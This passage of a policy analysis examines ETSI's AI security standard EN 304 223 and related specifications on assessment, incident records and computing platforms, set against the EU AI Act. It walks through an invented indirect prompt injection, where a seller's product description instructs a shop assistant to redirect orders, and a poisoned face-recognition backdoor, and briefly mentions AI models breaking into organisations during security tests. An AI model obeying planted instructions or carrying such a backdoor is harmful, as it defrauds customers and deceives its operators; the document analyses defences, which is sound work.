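- **Monitoring internal states (5.4.2-3).** This means watching the activity inside a model as well as its answers.
- **A log of changes to prompts (5.2.4-3).** This would show who altered the assistant's standing instructions, and when.
- **The address and date of each scraped web page (5.2.4-2.1).** This is the minimum record that ETSI suggests for training data.
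- **A working version to go back to (5.2.1-3.1).** This is the provision that DSIT weakened after its consultation.
- **New tests after a major update (5.4.1-2).** ETSI suggests treating such an update as a new model.

Some of these would make bad requirements. The shop cannot see the internal states of a model that runs on another company's computers. It may also be impossible to restore a good version, and the guide warns that a company may have to train a new model after an attack, for instance if the old one was poisoned from the beginning. Independent testers are expensive for a small firm, although the guide suggests a small developer could invite volunteers from the open-source community.

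The recommendation on logs is much harder to defend. Logs that nobody reads can help an investigator after an attack, but the shop won't learn of an attack from them. Requiring the shop to review its logs at intervals it chooses would add little to its workload.

Page-level records matter because a few hundred poisoned pages can be enough to plant a backdoor. A Developer has to document where its public training data came from (5.2.4-2), but naming a large web archive might satisfy this requirement without helping the Developer trace a poisoned page.

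The standard is inconsistent on prompts. Under provision 5.1.2-3, Developers "shall" keep an audit trail that covers the "lifecycle management" of prompts. That seems to require recording changes, and the guide advises putting the system prompt under version control to meet this provision. Six principles later, however, the standard only recommends a log of changes to system prompts. An assessor could reasonably fail a Developer for having no such log, but the Developer would also have reasonable grounds to appeal.

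### Prompt injection has no provision of its own

Suppose the shop also sells furniture from other companies, which write their own product descriptions. A dishonest seller hides an instruction in a description, telling any AI assistant to change the delivery address on the customer's open order. When a customer asks about the product, the assistant reads the description and follows the instruction, so the customer's new sofa goes to someone else. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant.

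In its introduction, ETSI gives indirect prompt injection as one of the reasons why AI needs special attention. (Another is "model obfuscation", which it never defines.) The term does not appear again. Earlier, a summary by arc42 credited the standard with addressing prompt injection. That is true only in the sense that several general provisions can apply to it:

- Systems have to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" (5.1.2-2). ETSI's definition of such attacks covers crafted inputs that cause unintended outcomes, so the seller's sentence qualifies.
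- Companies have to check and clean data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1), but "when designing the model". The shop did not design the model, and the seller's sentence arrives months after launch. The guide reads the provision more broadly and applies it to incoming prompts from users, which still leaves out product descriptions.
- Threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI (5.1.3-1). ETSI's three examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.
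- Developers should make sure that a model's outputs do not give System Operators or End-users "unintended influence over the system" (5.2.5-4.1). The seller is neither.

The first of these is the only one that clearly requires the shop to do something about the seller. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed through adaptive attacks that nobody can fully meet it, and ETSI notes in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite any controls. The standard doesn't specify how much resistance to attack is enough, so an assessor has to decide.

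The rule on permissions offers better protection because it does not depend on how the model responds to the attack. If the order system changes an address only after the customer confirms by email, the attack fails even when the model follows the seller's instructions. The guide contains a similar case, in which a company stops a hiring chatbot from sending email after an attacker abuses that ability through prompt injection. But the standard does not link the permissions rule to prompt injection. A shop unaware of indirect prompt injection could assess the assistant's permissions honestly and conclude that it needs to change addresses, because customers ask for that every day.

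The guide covers this subject much better. Unlike the standard, it defines prompt injection, warns that a chatbot that summarises documents may be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, and recommends testing for hidden instructions in uploaded PDF files.

If the model company cannot resolve a threat, the shop also has to tell its End-users about it, and ETSI recommends "detailed descriptions of the risks" (5.1.3-2). This makes sense for business customers, but the End-users of a public shop include anyone with a web browser, so a detailed warning would also show dishonest sellers how to carry out an attack.

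### Provisions that do not mean what they say

ETSI defines Affected Entities as individuals and technologies "that are not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Taken literally, this includes people whom an AI system doesn't affect at all and excludes those it affects directly. ETSI probably meant people who are indirectly affected. DSIT had created the category because respondents pointed out that "end-user" left out consumers affected by an AI system.

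The practical damage is limited, since only one provision uses the term, a recommendation to support End-users and Affected Entities during and after a security incident (5.3.1-3). It could still matter. The organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's security tests were not users of the system, and they fit neither category even though they were directly affected.

Other slips could cause arguments:

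- **Sharing a model.** A company that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model or training data has to "securely dispose of these assets" (5.5.1-1). That is sensible for a company that sells a model and keeps a forgotten copy. A company that wants to share ownership with a partner would have to delete what it is sharing.
- **Duties for customers.** End-users "shall protect sensitive data, such as training or test data" (5.2.1-4). End-users include consumers, so the furniture shop's customers have a duty under a standard that they will never read.
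- **Training.** ETSI defines "training" as exposing a model to labelled data, although language models learn mostly from text that nobody has labelled. A separate entry for "model training" avoids the problem.
- **Missing cross-references.** For details on securing data, ETSI sends readers to the clause on the supply chain, which has none. For provisions on open-source software it sends them to the clause on infrastructure, which does not mention the subject.
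- **The old code.** The definition of End-users still explains what "the voluntary Code" expects of companies.

The last of these shows where the text came from. All five were already in the April 2025 specification, and the national vote was the obvious chance to correct them. A sympathetic assessor will read most of them as intended, but a European Standard should mean the same thing to companies and assessors in more than 30 countries, many of which will work from a translation.

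### Duties without numbers

Hardly any provision contains a number or another measurable threshold. The guide sometimes offers one, though only as an example:

| Provision | ETSI's requirement | Example in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-2 | Staff stay aware of the latest threats | Large organisations review training material at least once a year |
| 5.2.2-2 | Controls against attacks through an API | A limit of "X requests per minute per user" |
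| 5.2.2-5 | A plan for managing incidents | A 20% jump in fraud signals starts an investigation |
| 5.2.3-1 | Secure processes for the software supply chain | Patch critical flaws within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30 |
| 5.2.3-4 | Users hear about a model update beforehand | At least one month's notice |

ETSI includes the "X" in its published guide and explains there that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

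Protecting model weights is the most serious case, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. Where weights could be confidential, Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" (5.2.1-4.2). For a retailer's small model that predicts sofa sales, an ordinary password-protected server may be proportionate. Someone who stole the weights of one of the most capable language models would gain a model that was very expensive to train, and could remove its safeguards. The guide suggests that a large model provider encrypt its weights and store them in an isolated enclave, but neither document specifies how capable an attacker the protections should stop. A provider could therefore call its protections proportionate even if they would stop casual snooping by employees but not a foreign intelligence service.

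System Operators have similar freedom. They have to apply controls to the risks they find, taking into account the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3). A company that tolerates more risk therefore has to apply fewer controls, even if its customers bear the consequences.

### The case for open wording

General requirements make sense for a standard on AI security. Detailed ones age quickly because researchers keep breaking the defences. If the group had turned its 2021 survey of defences into requirements, it could have forced companies to install some that researchers had already defeated. The rule on permissions names no technology, so it applies as well to an AI agent in 2026 as to the chatbots its drafters had in mind. The same text also has to work for both a three-person firm and a company that trains language models. A 48-hour limit for critical patches, for example,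 may be too slow for the language model company while being impossible for the small firm to meet.

DSIT made a similar argument when it refused to add more detail to the code. Its other argument, based on its consultation, is weaker. It wrote that "a majority" of respondents had found the level of detail sufficient, but the figure was 45%, with 32% disagreeing and 23% unsure. Even among those who answered yes and explained why, the most common request was for more detail. DSIT offered them the guide, which is a good answer for companies that want to do well, but companies that want to do the minimum don't have to read it.

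Respondents also worried about the burden of the code. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected it to have financial or other effects on them, though very few supplied figures. DSIT replied that a successful attack costs more than good security, which is plausible for many companies, but the consultation did not measure this. Other respondents wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once.

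Open wording is easiest to defend when a standard fixes a result and leaves the method to the company. Much of EN 304 223 does neither. Many of its requirements are for a company to have something, such as a plan, an inventory, a policy or an assessment. An assessor can easily check that a company has a recovery plan, and the standard requires the company to test it, but the text gives no basis for deciding whether recovery in three weeks is good enough. Where the standard does require a result, such as withstanding attacks, it gives no way to measure it. This is hard to reconcile with ETSI's own expectation, described by Cadzow in 2024, that every requirement should be unambiguous and testable.

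A provision can be testable without naming a technology or a number. For example, ETSI could have required System Operators to set, publish and keep to a time limit for fixing critical flaws. A small shop could choose 14 days and a company that develops models 24 hours, customers could compare the limits, and an assessor could check the dates. Currently, one company can take two days to fix such a flaw and another six months, and both can claim to comply until someone applying TS 104 216 decides otherwise.

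## Specifications for conformity assessment, incident reporting and computing platforms

TS 104 216 is ETSI's planned method for assessing whether AI systems comply with EN 304 223. In January 2026, Wired-GOV described it as still in development. Later that year the committee published specifications for recording AI incidents and for securing the computers that run AI models.

| Number | Subject | Status |
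|---|---|---|
| TS 104 216 | Assessing compliance with EN 304 223 | In development in January 2026 |
| TS 104 158-1 | A directory of AI incident resources | Published March 2026 |
| TS 104 158-2 | A standard incident record | Published March 2026 |
| TS 104 033 | Security of AI computing platforms | Published May 2026 |

### How a provision becomes a check

No published version of TS 104 216 is known. In July 2026 the committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, showed the other three specifications but not this one, although it shows only a selection. It is therefore still unclear what evidence assessors will ask for, who may act as an assessor and what verdicts they can give. A company can claim compliance with the European Standard without using the method, because ETSI lists it there as an informative reference.

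ETSI's earlier standard for internet-connected consumer devices, EN 303 645, gives some idea of what to expect. It has its own assessment method, and Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* suggested that this method might become the basis for a specification the European Commission had requested for internet-connected radio equipment.

EN 303 645 also has a checklist, which the committee copied into ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). Each provision has a row showing whether it is mandatory or recommended and when it applies. For instance, a rule about passwords applies only if people or machines can log in to the device with a password. Two blank columns are for recording whether the product meets the provision, and how.

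Provision 5.2.4-1.2 of EN 304 223 would fit easily into such a row. Developers have to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. Suppose the bank buys its face-recognition model from a software company as a set of 12 files. An assessor could then proceed like this:

1. **Applicability.** The seller is a Developer and hands over components, so the provision applies. It would not apply to a company that only answers queries through an API.
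2. **Evidence.** The seller provides a list of the 12 files and the hash it released for each.
3. **Check.** The assessor downloads the files, computes their hashes and compares them with the list.
4. **Verdict.** The seller passes if all 12 match, and fails if a hash is missing or different.

Two assessors should get the same result, but they could disagree about details. ETSI doesn't name a hash function, and with some old ones an attacker can produce two different files with the same hash. It also doesn't require Developers to sign the hashes, although the group advised this in its data report. The provision's stated purpose is to let customers verify that the components are authentic, so a strict assessor might insist on a signature even though an assessor who reads the text literally would accept the unsigned list.

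Provision 5.1.2-2, on withstanding attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, is much harder to assess because it doesn't set a required level of resistance. An assessor could ask for documents that show which attacks the company considered and how it defended against them, but a company with excellent documents can still have a weak system.

The assessor could instead attack the system. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time and two assessors each try it 50 times. Each has a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed, so if one successful attack is enough to fail the system, there is a 46% chance that the assessors reach opposite verdicts. To avoid this, TS 104 216 would have to specify the number of attempts and a tolerable success rate. It would also have to list which attacks to try, and any fixed list would soon be out of date. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors choose the attacks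 but require them to publish which ones they chose, the number of attempts and the results along with the verdict.

The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, expects EN 304 223 to help organisations produce evidence for audits, and mentions conformity assessment as one way to spread its use. No assessor is known to have used TS 104 216.

### What an incident record contains

The committee calls its reporting scheme the AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE). The first part, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people, property, communities or the environment, a breach of rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so. If an engineer found the bank's yellow-sticker backdoor before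 a thief used it, it would be a hazard rather than an incident.

The second part, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026), defines a record with 30 fields, eight of them mandatory. One field holds a version number, and the others follow the 29 criteria in OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Here is part of a record for an invented incident in which thieves use the sticker. Asterisks mark the mandatory fields.

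| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version* | 1.0.1 |
| Title* | Backdoor in a face-recognition login |
| Description* | Thieves used a visual trigger to open 12 customers' accounts |
| Relation of the AI system to the incident* | Direct cause |
| Submitter* | The bank's security team, with address and email; AI system developer or provider |
| Supporting material* | Link to the bank's investigation report |
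| Severity* | Incident |
| Harm type* | Economic/property |
| Date of first occurrence | 2026-09-14 |
| Country | Belgium |
| Consequence | Economic losses: €60,000 |
| Unintended or wrongful use | Yes: somebody had planted the trigger |
| Parties affected | Consumer; business |
| Link to training data | Yes: a supplier's photographs had 100 false labels |
| Link to the model | Yes: it accepts any face when the trigger is present |
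| AI task | Recognition/object detection |
| Autonomy level | High-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop) |
| Action taken | Ceasing; remediation |
| Steps to reproduce | Left blank, because other banks may have the same backdoor |

The record would give a regulator a good overview. It is less useful to another bank that bought photographs from the same supplier, because that bank needs the supplier's name and the hashes of the 100 files, and the record has no dedicated field for either. The reporting bank could put both in the free text about training data, but it might hesitate because the record also has no field for restricting who may read it. ETSI has announced a third part of the scheme, a "Security Container", which might deal with these problems.

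ETSI also provides the record as a template in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. The template is missing commas and has "tbd" where web addresses should be, so ordinary software cannot load it. It also contradicts the written specification. For example, the specification requires a name and an email address in the submitter field, but the template allows only one of six fixed phrases, such as "AI system user".

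ETSI made other errors when it copied the OECD's lists. The list of severity levels includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster". The list of AI tasks omits "content generation", which is what language models do. These errors are easy to correct, but until ETSI does so, companies will have to fix the template themselves, and their records may not be compatible.

### Who would exchange the records

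ETSI's intended users are independent collectors of incident reports, government authorities with their own repositories, and companies that deal with security problems in their AI products. Several collections of AI incidents already exist, but their records have different structures, and users have no common way to find them.

ETSI therefore specifies a directory instead of a central database. Each entry has five mandatory fields: version, resource type, name, address and contact. The resource can be a repository, a technical specification, extra information about incidents, or another directory. Suppose a Belgian authority lists its repository in a directory and a university copies that directory to its own server. Anyone who searches the copy can then find the bank's record, and no central office has to approve anything.

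ETSI took this design from the Global CVE community, which Luxembourg's computer incident centre supports. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a system that numbers each publicly known software flaw so that people know they mean the same one. A vulnerability differs from an incident because a flaw may never harm anyone, or may lead to hundreds of incidents.

ETSI adopted the decentralised structure but didn't connect its records to CVE numbers. If the thieves had also exploited a numbered flaw in the bank's software, the bank could mention the number only in free text. ETSI does define an identifier for AI incidents, but neither the directory entry nor the incident record has a field for it. If the bank, a customer and a journalist each submitted a record of the thefts, software couldn't easily match the three records to the same incident.

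Neither part obliges a company to report anything. ETSI lists four provisions from the April 2025 version of its baseline requirements as "information sharing obligations", but three are about a company's own logs, audit trail and recovery plans. The fourth only recommends helping users during and after an incident.

The AI Act, which ETSI quotes at length, requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if somebody has died. ETSI's record has no field for the date the provider learned of the incident, so an authority could not tell from the record alone whether the report was on time.

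For a theft like this one, an AICIE record would probably be voluntary extra work for the bank. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial companies already report major computer incidents on standard templates under another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. They need to file an additional report under the AI Act only if an incident involves fundamental rights.

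The Commission also intends to align its monitoring of AI incidents with the OECD's framework, so the framework is a sensible basis for ETSI's record. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are also turning the framework's criteria into a standard, ISO/IEC 25870. According to NIST, the working draft specifies a "minimally sufficient set of data elements" for describing an incident. BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents* describes the standard as intended for organisations of all kinds, from companies to charities. If the ETSI and ISO/IEC standards end up with different fields, companies will have to convert records between them, which is the problem ETSI set out to solve.

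No company, collector or authority is known to exchange AICIE records. ETSI's example directory lists an ETSI repository, with "[TBD]" after the address.

### Protecting the computers that run AI

An AI computing platform is the hardware and software that hosts AI applications. It usually includes accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors that speed up a model's calculations. The bank might rent part of a platform in a data centre and share its chips with other customers, whom ETSI calls tenants. Phones and small devices are outside the main scope.

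The group described such platforms in ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (GR SAI 009, February 2023). By the end of that year it also had a draft Group Specification, which the committee converted into its own format in December and finished as TS 104 033 nearly two and a half years later.

The assets to protect are models, training and test data, the inputs and results of inference, and logs. ETSI specifies seven services to protect them, listed here with what each would do for the bank. "Required" means the platform "shall" provide the service.

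| Service | Use for the bank | Status | Among the services of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection in transmission and storage | Keeps the model and photographs secret on networks and disks | Required | Yes |
| Protection in processing | Keeps them in an isolated environment while the chips use them | Required | No |
| Accelerator isolation | Stops other tenants from using the bank's share of a chip | Required | Yes |
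| Training recovery | Resumes training after a fault or attack | Required | Yes |
| Inference attack detection | Looks for evasion and attempts to copy the model | Recommended | Yes |
| Log protection | Limits who can read or change AI-related logs | Required | Yes |
| Model bill of materials | Protects a list of the data and earlier models used in training | Recommended | No |

Encryption is the usual way to protect a stored model, but a processor normally has to decrypt the model before using it. An administrator or an attacker with full control of the operating system might then be able to copy it from memory. In confidential computing, the hardware protects the connection between the main processor and the accelerator, and reserves an isolated area on each that even the platform's administrators cannot read. ETSI also recommends tying decryption to a particular accelerator, so that a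 thief who copies the encrypted model to another machine cannot run it.

The platform first has to start safely. In a secure boot, a small piece of trusted code checks the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then does the same for the one after it. If an attacker has altered the operating system, it fails its check.

The bill of materials would help the bank trace the 100 false labels to a supplier. ETSI warns that attackers could also use the document to find a model's weaknesses, so it advises companies to keep sensitive entries private and include only what suits the purpose.

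### From framework to requirements

The group could not use "shall" in its 2023 report, but the committee uses it in the specification for what a platform has to achieve, and leaves most of the design to the manufacturer. The committee moved the detailed descriptions of components into an annex and in March 2026 changed every "shall" there to "should". This division is good because a buyer can test whether one tenant can read another's data, but not which internal module prevents it. The committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, calls the specification a significant step towards "concrete and actionable security requirements" (ETSI, 2026).

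Some of the requirements are concrete, such as disabling external test ports after manufacture and blocking remote logins to accounts with full control of the system. But the ability to check an AI model for tampering before running it is only recommended. If an attacker replaced the bank's login model, a platform could meet every integrity requirement and still run the replacement. The required access controls would make the swap harder but would not reveal it.

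The wording can also confuse an assessor. In the clause on logs, ETSI writes that the service "shall satisfy the following requirements", but then uses "should" in three of the five items. Those three are presumably recommendations, though a lawyer could argue that the opening "shall" makes them mandatory.

An annex shows how platforms can support EN 304 223. For the vague provision 5.1.2-2, on withstanding attacks and failures, it points to four parts of the specification: monitoring of networks and operating systems, resilience, training recovery and inference attack detection. The provision is mandatory in EN 304 223, but the specification requires only training recovery and recommends the other three.

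ETSI also seems to have mixed up two entries. It lists network and system monitoring as the response to adversarial attacks, and inference attack detection as a response to system failure. Someone wearing patterned glasses to fool a bank's face recognition sends an ordinary picture over an ordinary connection, so only inference attack detection would have much chance of catching the attack.

The committee added that a platform should be able to isolate "prompt, data and reasoning" to prevent injection attacks by malicious users. EN 304 223 has no separate provision on prompt injection. ETSI suggests using separate software processes or hardware channels for the isolation. This may stop one user from tampering with another's prompts, but it does less against the dishonest furniture seller. The model has to read the seller's product description together with the customer's question to answer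 it, so keeping the two in separate channels until then does not help.

Some of the text is still only a framework. ETSI adopted the threat analysis of February 2023 "without change", and for most of the mechanisms it refers readers to the old report. It also applies its rules for consumer devices to data centres. A table meant to show where the specification covers the 14 groups of rules is blank for 11 of them, and the attached checklist still refers to "the consumer IoT device".

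ETSI's announcement of June 2026 names no company that uses the specification, and none is known to have adopted it. The trade publication Help Net Security covered it in *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. Platform owners may soon have a second set of rules to consider, since the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was drafting security requirements for AI cloud platforms at about the same time, in *1st Revised baseline text for X.sr-AIcp* (2026).

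## What the standards count for in European law and in practice

ETSI replaced its industry group with a committee in 2023, mainly to gain access to the European Commission's standardisation requests. Three years later, the committee does not appear to have written any standards at the Commission's request. The Commission sent its request on the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI gave its share of the work on the Cyber Resilience Act to a different committee. Companies can follow EN 304 223, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity with either law.

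### From request to presumption

EU product laws usually set a general goal and leave the technical details to standards. A standard gains legal effect in six steps, which the European Commission outlined in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

| Step | What happens | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for standards, and they accept or refuse | No request |
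| 2. Drafting | A technical committee writes the text and states which legal requirements it covers | The committee adapted a British code |
| 3. Vote | National standards organisations comment and vote | Adopted in December 2025 |
| 4. Assessment | The Commission compares the standard with its request and the law | None |
| 5. Citation | The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal | None under the AI Act by 21 October 2026 |
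| 6. Presumption | Authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers | None |

EN 304 223 completed the third step without the first. The Estonian catalogue lists "None" in its field for the directives or regulations behind the standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard supported the Act at that time, and it covered quality management.

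That standard, EN 18286, went through all six steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

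Suppose a software company sells banks a system that scores loan applicants, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. If the company follows a cited cybersecurity standard, an authority that doubts the system's security has to show what is wrong with it. If the company follows EN 304 223 instead, it can offer this as evidence but has to persuade the authority that ETSI's 72 provisions achieve what the law requires.

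A request alone would not solve this problem, because the Commission would probably want a different text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) for the AI Act calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for checking compliance, where applicable, but EN 304 223 has few such criteria.

### Article 15 and who received the request

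Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. ETSI's group had covered most of these attacks in its reports by 2021.

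The duty probably would not apply to the bank's face-recognition login, because the Act does not count a biometric system as high-risk if its sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Face recognition that picks a person out of a crowd, however, is high-risk. The duty probably would not apply to the furniture shop's assistant either.

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, five months before ETSI announced its new committee. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request to reflect the final text of the Act. It could have included ETSI then, but it again chose only CEN and CENELEC, describing the new request as a continuation of work already under way. *AI Security Standards* (Cadzow, 2025), a presentation from May 2025, had noted that ETSI "has not been invited" to take part.

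The new request covers ten subjects, of which cybersecurity is the eighth. The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC less than ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, and they missed that deadline too. They must also report how they have taken ETSI's work into account, "as appropriate". ETSI has an agreement with their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, that lets experts from each side attend the other's related meetings. ETSI can therefore influence the text but does not decide on it.

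### The rival cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the joint committee's draft numbered prEN 18282, went to national members for comment in May 2026. In September, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed it as under development.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (May 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems in use, but not those built only for research | High-risk systems; others may use it |
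| Whose duties | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Mainly providers, who put a system on the market under their own name |
| Ordinary IT security | Included | Left to other standards |
| Prompt injection | One mention, in the introduction | Definitions of direct and indirect forms; a clause on threats to generative AI |
| Link to the AI Act | A separate ETSI report | An annex that matches the standard to the Act |

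The draft addresses some weaknesses in ETSI's documents. For each main type of attack, it groups measures under the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control", which ETSI's 2024 report on defences did not do. It also has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, evasion and leaks of confidential information, and one on acceptance criteria. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate.

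Assessors may still face difficult decisions. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation, but two assessors could disagree about that justification.

A company that follows only the draft prEN 18282 would not cover ordinary security, such as protecting the servers. It could use EN 304 223 for part of that, and for duties such as preparing an incident plan. But prEN 18282 has no normative references, so it does not require companies to use any ETSI document.

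CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure for their delayed AI standards. They can skip the final vote if the national comment stage ends with a positive result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but mistakes that national experts have pointed out could remain in the first edition.

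### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because of "the delayed preparation of standards", according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the amendment entered into force. Most of the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply six days later. Article 15 therefore does not bind anyone yet.

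| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard, as of June 2026 |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems, such as loan scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (originally 2 August 2027) |

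EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to legal effect. If CEN-CENELEC keep to their January date and the Commission works at the same speed, the cybersecurity standard could give a presumption of conformity from mid-April 2027. Providers of stand-alone systems would then have about seven and a half months to apply it. The request expires less than seven weeks after the January date, so a further delay might force the Commission to extend the request.

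ETSI's best remaining opportunity under the AI Act may be general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It points providers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on, and this protection is a natural subject for the committee.

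### ETSI's own comparison with the AI Act

In May 2025 ETSI (2025) published TR 104 065, the committee's comparison of the AI Act with ETSI's work. The report acknowledges that ETSI "cannot simply choose to publish" a harmonised standard and was not preparing any for the Act at the time. But it presents TS 104 223, the predecessor of EN 304 223, as a way for companies to prepare products that conform to the Act.

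One table matches the 13 principles of TS 104 223 to articles of the Act. For example, it links the principle on human responsibility to Article 14 on human oversight, and the principle on the supply chain to Articles 10 and 15. It links seven principles to Article 15. Because the table matches whole principles to whole articles, the company selling the loan-scoring system can't use it to tell which provisions address the Act's requirement for measures against poisoning, or whether they would be enough. ETSI calls its mapping of documents "indicative" and warns that following a document may not fully achieve an article's intent.

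The report is also inconsistent. Its main table goes through the Act article by article, but the entry for Article 15 does not mention TS 104 223. It refers instead to ETSI's specification on explicability and says that metrics are "gaining interest". A third table marks eight documents, including the report on deepfakes, as relevant to "All" of the Act. That can't be literally true, since the Act has chapters on penalties and enforcement authorities.

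The report was meant to find gaps and ways to fill them, but it identifies only a few:

- **Keeping documents.** Providers have to keep records for ten years, which none of ETSI's AI documents specifically covers.
- **Logging.** The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. ETSI's specification on explicability warns that a detailed record of every decision could overload a system. A company that follows this advice might keep less than the Act demands.
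- **Human oversight.** ETSI notes that Article 14 may keep some AI agents off the market. It suggests that methods from functional safety might allow "reasonable oversight" without a person taking part in each decision, and describes this as a matter for further study.

The comment on agents is the most useful of these because it identifies a practical problem that a future standard could address. The Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, which is hard when the system is an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

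### The Cyber Resilience Act

ETSI did receive a standardisation request under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission sent it to all three European standards organisations in February 2025. They accepted it on 3 April, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

ETSI (2025) gave the work to a group within its general cybersecurity committee, TC CYBER. In August 2026 that group's 17 final drafts went to 41 organisations across Europe for comment. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists the products they cover, including operating systems, routers, firewalls, browsers, password managers, smart home security systems and internet-connected toys. None of the 17 categories is AI, and none of the drafts came from the AI committee. However, a product that contains AI, such as a browser with a built-in AI assistant, would still fall under the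 draft for its category.

ETSI hopes the drafts will become harmonised standards. Poireault reported that ETSI expected final versions by December 2026, a year before the law applies in full. All 17 drafts belong to the same EN 304 series as EN 304 223, which could mislead buyers. A supplier that advertises compliance with "EN 304 223" may seem to be claiming a legal status that the standard doesn't have.

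The first standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026. It sets general principles for many kinds of product, and more than 30 standards are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The two laws overlap when a high-risk AI system is also a product with digital elements, such as loan-scoring software that a bank installs on its own servers. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

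1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
2. The manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that law requires.
3. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act demands.

The third condition requires the manufacturer to deal with attacks such as data poisoning, in addition to using encryption and regular updates. EN 304 223 could help it do so, but only a cited standard would give it a presumption of conformity. The AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness apply separately. If the company offers loan scoring only as an online service, it usually has to comply with the AI Act but not the Cyber Resilience Act.

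### Who uses EN 304 223

There is little public evidence that anyone uses EN 304 223. National organisations in Estonia and elsewhere have adopted the standard, but ETSI's rules oblige them to, so their adoption is not evidence of demand. The known documents that build on it, such as the guide and the specification for computing platforms, come mainly from the committee that wrote it. No certification scheme or public tender is known to require it.

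EN 304 223 is most likely to catch on in Britain, because it began as a British code. The British government also wants to develop a market for outside checks on AI. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. These companies could offer checks against the standard. The government behind the code and the roadmap has since left office.

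ETSI's consumer device standard, EN 303 645, is an encouraging precedent for EN 304 223. Both grew out of voluntary British codes, and in 2024 Britain made a few of the device standard's main provisions compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords. Parts of EN 304 223 could become compulsory in the same way, though a rule about passwords is much easier to check than one about resisting attacks on AI.

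### An early baseline or one standard too many?

Cadzow argues that without standards, people will deal with AI security "too late to matter" or not at all. The AI Act's delays strengthen his case. EN 304 223 came out two years before the first high-risk systems have to comply with Article 15, and it also suits the many systems that the article will never cover. The furniture shop can download it for free and use it to limit what its assistant may do. CEN and CENELEC standards usually cost money, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

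Others worry about duplication. Bezombes and colleagues, including Cadzow, warned against "negative competition", and techUK's members had doubts about a new British code. Neither source measured how much confusion or extra work overlapping standards cause.

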